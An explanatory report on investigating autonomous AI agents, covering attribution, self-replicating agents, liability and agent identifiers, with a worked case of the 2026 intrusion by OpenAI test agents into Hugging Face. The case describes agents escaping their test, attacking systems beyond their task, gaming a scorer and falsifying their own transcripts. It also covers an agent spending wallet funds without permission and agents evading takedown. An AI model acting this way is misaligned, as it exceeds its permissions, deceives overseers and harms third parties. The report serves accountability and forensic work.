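# Lawful Investigation and Audit of Autonomous AI Agents

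## What investigators need to find out, and why a missing operator makes it difficult

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, buy goods and trade. Lawful investigation and audit of these agents aims to establish what an agent did and who is responsible for it, using methods that a court or regulator would accept. It draws on computer forensics, financial investigation and corporate law. The field is new, because OpenAI released its first agent, which used a web browser to order groceries and book flights, in January 2025.

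*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who hands an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, whether it may hire others, and when it must report back. If customers later complain of fraud, an investigator needs to find out what the agent did, what it controls and whom it dealt with. The agent's actions include listings, payments, messages and logins, and the investigator needs to know their order and on whose instruction the agent took them. The agent may control money, accounts, rented servers and copies of itself. Its counterparties (those it paid, hired, traded with or exchanged messages with) may be people, companies or other agents, and each may hold evidence or stolen money.

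An investigation starts from a suspected wrong and concerns particular events. It often meets resistance and may rely on legal compulsion, such as a subpoena or a warrant. An audit is a routine check, usually done with the cooperation of the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the accounts it runs on. The auditor tests whether the agent stays within its permissions and whether its records are good enough to reconstruct its actions later. Investigators depend on this work because they mostly find only the records that someone decided to keep. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will be enough even when an operator is present, because agents make decisions that people cannot easily interpret, too quickly and on too large a scale for people to supervise.

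### The parts of an agent and who holds their records

An agent is an assembly, and different parties usually supply the pieces. The table gives the common arrangement.

| Part | What it does | Who usually holds records | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Works out the next step | The model provider, which runs the model and answers the agent's calls | Requests and replies, their times, the account that paid |
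| Surrounding software | Stores the goal and memory, calls the model repeatedly, carries out its choices | The operator | The transcript: inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results |
| Tools | Browse, send email, run code, place orders | The services that receive the requests | Orders, messages, logins, network addresses |
| Credentials | Give the agent access to accounts and services | The operator and the services that issued them | Who applied, which permissions they got, when the agent used them |
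| Host | Runs the agent's own software | The cloud company or network that owns the computers | The customer's account and payments, stored files, connections |
| Wallet | Holds and spends money | A bank or payment company, or a public ledger for cryptocurrency | Amounts, times and recipients, though a ledger gives addresses without names |

Evidence of a single purchase may therefore lie with five or six organisations, several of them abroad, and each deletes old logs on its own schedule. Attribution means joining these records into a chain from the observed action to a particular run of the agent, then to an account, and finally to a responsible person. The transcript is the most informative single record, but it is also the easiest for the operator to alter or withhold, because the operator normally keeps it. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware is also the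 model provider and host, so no outside company has logs of the agent's reasoning. Investigators must then start from the tools, the counterparties and the money.

### Inattentive, hidden and gone

People speak loosely of agents that "nobody" runs. The phrase covers three situations, and they call for different work.

Investigators can find an inattentive operator, but that operator was not supervising the agent closely enough when it acted. An incident at OpenAI is close to this case. Grigera Naón reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) that on 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. After failing to get free tokens, it spent some from a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value. OpenAI knew whose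 model it was and published an account, so the open questions were about authority and supervision rather than the operator's identity.

A hidden operator still directs the agent, or could, but has kept outsiders from connecting the two. Suppose someone rents a server under a false name, pays in cryptocurrency and has an agent sell tickets that do not exist. The buyers have only a web address and a wallet address. But the operator still has to log in, top up the account and collect the proceeds, and each of these acts can leave a trace with a company that a court can reach. Concealment does not always involve fraud. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect some developers to release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin began, and note that this would make it hard to reliably trace an agent to its builder.

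The operator may also be gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists three ways this can happen: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys that give access to the agent, or the agent belongs to a decentralised autonomous organisation (a body that its members run by voting through software) whose members have gradually left. The paper is speculative design based on an imaginary technical standard from 2035, and its scenes are fictional, but one fairly illustrates the legal problem. A family has the death certificate, the will and a court order concerning a dead man's trading agent, but no address at which to serve them.

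An operator who is gone looks the same from outside as one who is hiding. Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on a blockchain marks the moment of an owner's death, and the wallet keeps making payments as before. Investigators will rarely know at the start whether the operator is gone or hiding, so it is sensible to assume the operator is hiding until the evidence suggests otherwise. This takes some time, but wrongly assuming the operator is gone lets a living culprit pass for dead.

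### How an agent could keep itself running

An agent whose operator has gone normally stops when the prepaid balance runs out. A self-sovereign agent would be an exception, because it earns enough to pay for its own operation without a human sponsor. Qu and colleagues define such an agent as one that works without real-time oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts its methods when conditions change. They describe four levels leading to this state. At each level, investigators are interested in the remaining points of control, which are the parties that can identify, refuse, freeze or stop the agent because it depends on their service.

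At Level 1, the agent can use tools over long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can easily stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials.

At Level 2 the agent holds funds and pays its own way. The condition is that expected revenue over some period, say a week, at least equals operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

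Inference is the cost of calling the model, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. The condition concerns an average, so an agent that meets it can still go bankrupt in a bad week unless it has reserves. However much money it has, it still runs on a particular host or through an account that somebody opened with proof of identity, and whoever controls that host or account can switch it off.

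At Level 3 the agent rents new servers, transfers its keys and memory to them, and starts copies of itself. According to Qu and colleagues, the agent can persist only if new copies start faster than others take them down. Even when this condition is met, the copies may die out. If both rates are per copy and events are independent, a standard result on branching populations gives n copies with start rate s and a lower takedown rate d a probability of (d/s)^n of dying out. With s twice d, that probability is 50 per cent for a single copy and about 3 per cent for five. Early action by one host could thus end an agent that many hosts together could not end a month later. Once copies have spread, the parties that can control them are the providers of services every copy has to buy, above all model calls and cloud computing, and whoever can interrupt their payments.

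Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite strategies and code, test the changes and deploy them. The agent can then switch to another supplier or line of business when one refuses it, so a refusal works only if the alternatives refuse too. Qu and colleagues suggest powers to freeze or seize the agent's funds, and monitoring for unusual patterns of automated server rental. They also argue that central control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer but not impossible. That may be right, but an investigator only has to deal with one agent, and every supplier that could refuse it also has records of it.

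Investigators also need to know how the copies hold their money. A developer may give each copy an independent wallet, have all copies share one wallet, or let each copy keep its own wallet and pass surplus income to a second one shared with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first, because they pay the developer. They are also the ones that leave a money trail towards a person.

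### How near this is

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. Their main evidence on earning power was the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. They cited a score of 2.5 per cent from October 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026. Agents' costs have also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, offers the newer model at a lower price than version 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens.

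The index contains 240 projects worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. If clients paid that average for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent would have earned roughly $15 per attempt at the 2025 success rate and $97 at the July rate. In the July test, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. An agent that spent the full $150 on each project would have lost money on average, and would have to succeed on a quarter of its projects to break even.

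The calculation favours the agent because it assumes that success is as common on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and it leaves out the cost of finding clients, which the test supplies. A seller who failed on three orders in four would also soon lose its account on most freelance platforms. An agent can't easily check its own work either. 新智元 reports that automated reviewers overrated the work of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. But the argument of Qu and colleagues requires only one narrow trade in which an agent makes a profit, and low earning power is a weaker obstacle than the figure they cited suggests.

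Most of the agents known to run with their own wallets have not funded themselves through freelance work. Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the Phala Network developed and launched in 2024, is a population of agents that issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent may produce two offspring once the total value of its token reaches a threshold, then set at 500,000, and that holders of the parent's token vote on the offspring's character and purpose. Hu and Fangting report that some of these agents survived and others went extinct under market pressure, and that some exploited the mechanics of the platforms they used. Qu and colleagues class such projects as partial cases because most depend on a single source of income, usually joke currencies, which a change in one platform's policy can end. Spore.fun also has identifiable founders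 and voting token holders, so an investigator would have people to question.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes another experiment that went further in excluding its developers. The agent, tee_hee_he, had an account on the social network X and an Ethereum wallet whose credentials originated inside a sealed area of an Intel processor. No developer could act as the agent during the run, although a timed release allowed recovery afterwards. A sealed key is good evidence that the developers did not personally send a given message, but it also means that a court cannot simply order them to hand over the wallet while the run lasts.

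Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work joining the two fields, think that much of the talk about agents and wallets confuses automation with the ability to choose one's own actions or resist shutdown. A wallet provides only automation. It lets an agent pay without waiting for a person to approve, which the agent could also do through an ordinary bank's software. Whoever runs the servers or the model can still turn them off. Sealed hardware keeps the host from reading the keys, but the host can still cut the power. Allen and colleagues do list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems, but they leave open which of these threats are realistic.

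Hu and Fangting would answer that decentralised networks now also sell computing and model calls, so there may be no single server to turn off. The disagreement is more about infrastructure than intelligence, and *Conversable Complexity* (2026) makes the same point, drawing on earlier work on "sovereign agents". The documented cases better support Allen and colleagues, because none of these agents has been shown to survive a determined effort by its suppliers to stop it. For now, an investigator should expect to find a host, a model provider and a person who started the agent.

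### Why the law still looks for a person

US law gives people who develop or use an AI system little room to blame it for harm. Under a California statute enacted in 2025, as summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that it did so autonomously. They may still dispute causation, foreseeability and others' share of the fault. Contract law has taken a similar approach since 2000, when the federal E-SIGN Act provided that an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract if its action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

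The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took the same position in 2026. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier resisted applying that law to AI before anyone had shown harm. His tone changed after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson told an audience on 25 September that existing law covers companies' agents, and compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as effectively a federal standard, under which companies will need logs of who authorised a task, with what permissions and within what limits.

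*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the rule leaves important gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models. Criminal law is harder to apply than consumer law because the main US hacking statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. An operator who asked for a working app may not have intended the agent to break into a computer. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. Qu and colleagues warn that agents which copy and modify themselves may come to behave so differently from their original design that tracing a harmful act to its author means little in law.

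In most cases, the facts are a bigger obstacle than the legal principle. A claimant or prosecutor has to identify the operator, show that the agent that acted was the operator's, and prove what the operator instructed, permitted or knew. An inattentive company may have all of this evidence in its own logs. A hidden operator has a motive to destroy it, and an operator who has died cannot explain the instructions or supply the password.

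## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI owned the agents and the accounts they ran on, so it was an inattentive operator rather than a hidden one. Even so, the two companies didn't learn whose agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended.

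Four groups have since published findings. Hugging Face, the victim, worked from its own logs, and OpenAI, the operator, worked from its own records. Three outside researchers read transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and another group pieced together traces on the public web. Their accounts differ on some points, mostly because they had different evidence.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

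The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team had noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the agents exchanging messages through an internal software service, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

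The agents' traffic brought down the service on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The repairs addressed the service but not the agents' habit of pooling information, and the agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the restart.

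| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about network scanning; the test continues | |
| 5 July | Alert after an outage; staff repair the service and restart tests two days later | |
| 11–13 July | Staff do not notice the intrusion | Agents reach production systems; staff detect them and cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Company discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
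| 17 July | Company asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data | |
| 19 July | New alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and report them | Staff recognise the credentials, a hostname and a third-party account |
| 21 July | Company announces that its agents were responsible | |

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a long record of what the intruder had done but did not know who it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company suggested that this was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both explanations implied that somebody had misused a model, and neither covered a laboratory's own test.

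OpenAI held the agents' instructions, transcripts and accounts, and could have used them to answer most of Hugging Face's questions. But it had launched tens of thousands of agents that week, and its staff had no particular reason to search the agents' records for mentions of Hugging Face. They read the disclosure as a report of a security problem at a supplier.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which found an account on an outside storage platform where agents had been leaving files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face added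 that it had also found the hostname of an internal OpenAI server and the same storage account.

Any one of these clues would have been weak evidence on its own, but all three are very unlikely to have coincided within a few days by chance. Some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed on the public web, where an unrelated intruder could have found them. The storage account belonged to a third party whose credentials had also leaked, and a hostname may point to a company whose server someone else has taken over.

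The public disclosure of 16 July contained neither the hostname nor the storage account. With them, OpenAI could have searched its logs that day and perhaps saved four days. Publishing such details can warn an intruder or embarrass an innocent third party, so victims have good reasons to withhold them. Faster matching would therefore require a private way to exchange them.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

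Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security signals, first flagged suspicious activity. The company then had AI agents read the log of the attack, extract the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It estimates that the agents did in hours what would have taken people days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. The investigation required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

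Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. They used the company's own platform logs and a set of the agents' logs, which staff had retrieved from a third party's machine while expelling the intruder. The agents had used that machine as a base, and matching its logs to the platform's let investigators connect a command to its effect. Investigators also decoded most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

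The reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July. It starts two days before the intrusion that OpenAI describes because it includes the agents' preparations on the outside machine. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily counts of the actions, with 7,677, or 44 per cent of the total, on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

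Hugging Face could establish the damage fairly precisely. It found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one, and some operational records of search queries. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reported that agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code.

Neither company had found everything. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described over 80,000 pieces of attack material that the researchers had decoded from links on a public link-shortening service. Three of the researchers worked at Parse, a start-up, and had started by investigating attempts by OpenAI's agents to use Parse's product. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but had not known of this list, although it said that the contents duplicated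 material it already had. The links had stayed public for over two months, and some contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had revoked in July. A complete reconstruction depended partly on data held by the link-shortening service, which had no stake in the incident and may not have known that it held evidence.

### The inquiry inside OpenAI

The fullest account of the agents themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study risks from advanced AI. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the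 message board with over 70,000 messages and files. The computing alone came to about $300 per transcript, and few police forces or claimants could afford that for a case of this size.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards included in the public version.

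Schneier has asked why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US hacking statute. Because that statute requires intent, the agents' instructions are important evidence. The researchers found that the original prompts assigned ExploitGym tasks and told agents to use only the specified flaw. The later instructions came from other agents. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. An investigator who traces an action back to its instruction may therefore go through several agents before reaching a human-written prompt.

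The transcripts also show that many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task; one wrote that "The user only authorizes target server". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. The transcripts support OpenAI's position that it did not order the intrusion, but they do not settle whether its staff should have foreseen one after the alerts in June and July.

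The accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' commands that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning text, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they looked for a way to deceive the scorer because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, a check OpenAI had not set up.

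The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. An AI classifier labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, with the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and reasoning text may not reflect what drove an agent. Still, Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from commands alone that the agents were using deception to try to get past a check that did not exist.

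### Testing whether the records were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

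It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, this time selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The researchers traced 99 out of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the new set, though with sampling error the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent. Some transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so the researchers estimated that they had covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

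This method could also be useful in other investigations. An investigator with an independent list of an agent's actions, such as a victim's server log, can draw a sample from the list and check how many of the sampled actions appear in the operator's records. In the OpenAI inquiry, both sets of records came from the operator, so the test could not detect an action that was missing from both.

The fuller records changed the findings considerably. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but found that it was an agent's name. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

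### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents falsified some of the recorded tool calls or their results. In some cases they invented the result, and in others they ran a different command from the one recorded. The agents' reasoning shows that they hoped to fool the automatic scorer, and the researchers found little sign that they were trying to deceive human readers.

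All the false entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success. The search relied on an AI classifier that missed several cases the researchers found in other ways, and a skilful forgery would be harder to detect than a test. Wijk and colleagues therefore expect the real share to be somewhat higher than 7 per cent.

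In a report published the same day, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. But the researchers found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them as unredacted originals. The two accounts may refer to different logs or test runs; if not, they conflict.

In this case the agents had the motive and the means to edit their own transcripts, whereas an investigator would usually worry that the operator had done so. The best check is a record that the agents could not reach. For example, an investigator could use Hugging Face's server logs to detect a false entry about a command sent to Hugging Face, but not one about a command that never left OpenAI's network.

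The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The researchers used moments when an agent happened to see the current time to estimate the times in between, then checked their estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were mostly accurate, but they could easily be too imprecise to settle a dispute about which of two agents acted first.

### How independent the inquiry was

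OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. The questions did not cover the agents' message boards in May, their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, whether they had used the board to attack anyone else, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. A regulator would probably start with the safeguards and response, by asking why the tests went on after 27 June.

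OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, and withheld some details of how the research model had been trained. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

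The researchers could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out.

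The largest weakness may be the analysis. Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI switched off the model's cybersecurity filters for this work, which the commercial providers that Hugging Face first tried had not done for Hugging Face. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. They overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described an attacking agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

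Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They argue that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI, which is surely right. The firmest findings are those they could check by sampling or by reading the passages themselves, such as the coverage of the records and the existence of false entries. The counts of motives deserve less confidence. Having an unrelated model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

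### A known, solvent and cooperative operator

OpenAI was about as helpful an operator as an investigator could hope for. It had the money to hire outside experts and to let researchers run hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of analysis. It also had a reason to open its records, since they supported its claim that no employee had ordered the attack. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Delangue later credited the company's cooperation. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders special access to its models.

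Without that cooperation, Hugging Face would still have had its list of actions, the hostname and the storage account. A court might have ordered OpenAI to produce more evidence on that basis. If a hidden operator had run a downloaded model instead, there would have been no such hostname, and Hugging Face could have reconstructed much of the attack without learning who started the agents or why.

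OpenAI also found the answer partly by luck. The alert that led to it came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, separately from the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have had that alert to investigate and might have contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer.

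## Giving agents identifiers that others can check

An agent identifier is a label or credential made to show others which agent they are dealing with and, in some designs, who is responsible for it. The clues that connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion were never meant for this purpose.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents*, when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They left open which of an agent's outputs should carry an identifier, who should be able to see it, and whether it should point to a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. An identifier could be as simple as an extra line of text in a request to an online service. They also proposed an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the particular agent, and the people and companies behind it. In their example, a regulator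 hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on its transactions to a card, and asks the company deploying the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

### From the running agent to a person

The regulator's next step depends on what the identifier refers to. A model name narrows the search to that model's users, who may number in the millions. The software version narrows it further and can expose a fault that many agents share. An instance identifier identifies the running process that acted, with its own instructions, memory and permissions. An account identifier leads to whoever pays, although one account may run thousands of instances. The regulator can find someone able to answer a summons or pay damages only if the identifier leads to a responsible person or company.

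Investigators need to be able to link an agent instance to its owner. Once the process has stopped, an instance number means little unless it is tied to an owner. The owner's name alone is not enough either, because it doesn't show which of the owner's agents acted, or on what instructions. In the Hugging Face case, investigators with a label reading only "OpenAI" would still have had to search at length among the company's many agents.

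Existing systems often don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a November discussion among engineers about OAuth, a widely used system for giving software access to accounts. OAuth's identifiers have not always made this distinction.

### Signed web requests

Software can name itself when it visits a website, but anyone can make their software give another program's name. A network address is little better, because it often belongs to a cloud company that rents it out. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature.

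The operator, or the platform that runs its agents, creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent's software signs each request and includes that address. The receiving site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, then fetches the public key and checks the signature. The operator needs no one's approval to issue the identifier.

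The current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) treats the web address of the keys as the identifier. A valid signature proves that a holder of one of those keys signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. A companion draft at the IETF would let signers publish a card giving their identity and purpose, much as Chan and colleagues suggested, but the signers would write the cards themselves.

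One address may also cover many people. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes agents that members of the public direct but the hosting platform signs for, so a site sees the platform and not the customer. In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this code lets a site act against one abusive account without shutting out everyone else who uses the same agent. An investigator could quote this code when asking the platform for its records.

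A basic signature is weak evidence of what an agent requested, because it covers the name of the receiving site but not the page requested or the contents of an order. Until the signature expires, anyone who sees the request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A dishonest shop could therefore attach a genuine signature from a request it received to an invented order. Operators can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest, a short code computed from the contents, but both are optional.

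Operators also replace their keys, so a site that may need to prove a signature a year later should save the public key along with the request. Domain names lapse too, and a stranger who buys one could publish new keys at the old address, so investigators have to establish who controlled the domain on the day of the request.

Few agents sign their requests so far. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. At the end of October, few of Muse's requests carried a signature.

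### Credentials that record who authorised whom

A delegation credential is a signed statement that one party has allowed another to do certain things, within limits and until a set time. A common example is an OAuth token. When a user tells a calendar company that an app may read their calendar, the company issues the app a token listing its permissions and checks the token each time the app uses it. The token shows that somebody with access to the account approved those permissions. It usually doesn't state the purpose of a particular action, and anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it.

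Agents that hire other agents need a chain of such statements. Let A₁ be what the operator allows its agent to do, A₂ what that agent allows a second agent to do, and A₃ what the second agent allows a third to do. The usual rule is

A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

which means that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. According to IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), existing tokens typically fix the permissions when the issuer creates them, and often only the issuer's own policy stops a later agent from exceeding them. An outside company cannot check this from the token. It generally has no agreement with the issuer either, so it has little reason to trust the token in the first place.

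The rule may be too simple for commerce. Justin Richer pointed out at a July IETF meeting that delegation often expands rights within a limited scope, according to draft minutes (IETF, 2026). For example, a buying service may have a trade account with a supplier when its client does not.

Several groups are working on such chains. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that Vouched, an identity company, demonstrated its MCP-I framework in April. MCP-I combines agent identities with delegation credentials and produces an audit trail. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take its own proposals to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed.

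### Public registries and payment networks

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone with a wallet can register an agent by creating a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Separate registries hold feedback from clients and the results of outside checks. Anyone can read the entries and confirm which wallet controls a token and which wallets controlled it before.

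That history is useful because an operator cannot delete it, and a wallet address gives investigators a starting point for tracing money. But nobody checks the owner's name. The registry also doesn't prove that the agent now answering is the one that was registered, and an owner can sell the token along with the reputation it has collected. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, found that the standard was still a draft in early 2026 and that few people had used it on the blockchain.

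Card networks have an advantage because the bank that issues a card normally knows the cardholder. Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agents in 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests much as in Web Bot Auth, and merchants check the signatures against keys from Visa. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens that replace card numbers. Merchants can use these checks to confirm that the network has accepted an agent, and investigators can ask the issuing bank for the customer's name. The checks do not show what the customer told the agent to buy, and if the card was stolen, the bank's records will identify the victim.

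In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that would combine payment with identity. The owner's main wallet holds the funds, and each agent gets a separate virtual wallet with an allowance, a list of permitted merchants and a maximum transaction size (ID Tech Wire, *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments*, 2026). This would tie a payment to a particular agent as well as to an account. At launch, customers could reserve names but not yet make payments.

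Other systems require less identification. With x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, a website responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The two sides need no earlier billing relationship, so the seller may learn only the buyer's wallet address.

### Work at NIST and the IETF

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has treated agent identity mainly as a company security issue. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. It could improve a cooperative operator's records, but a hidden operator could ignore it.

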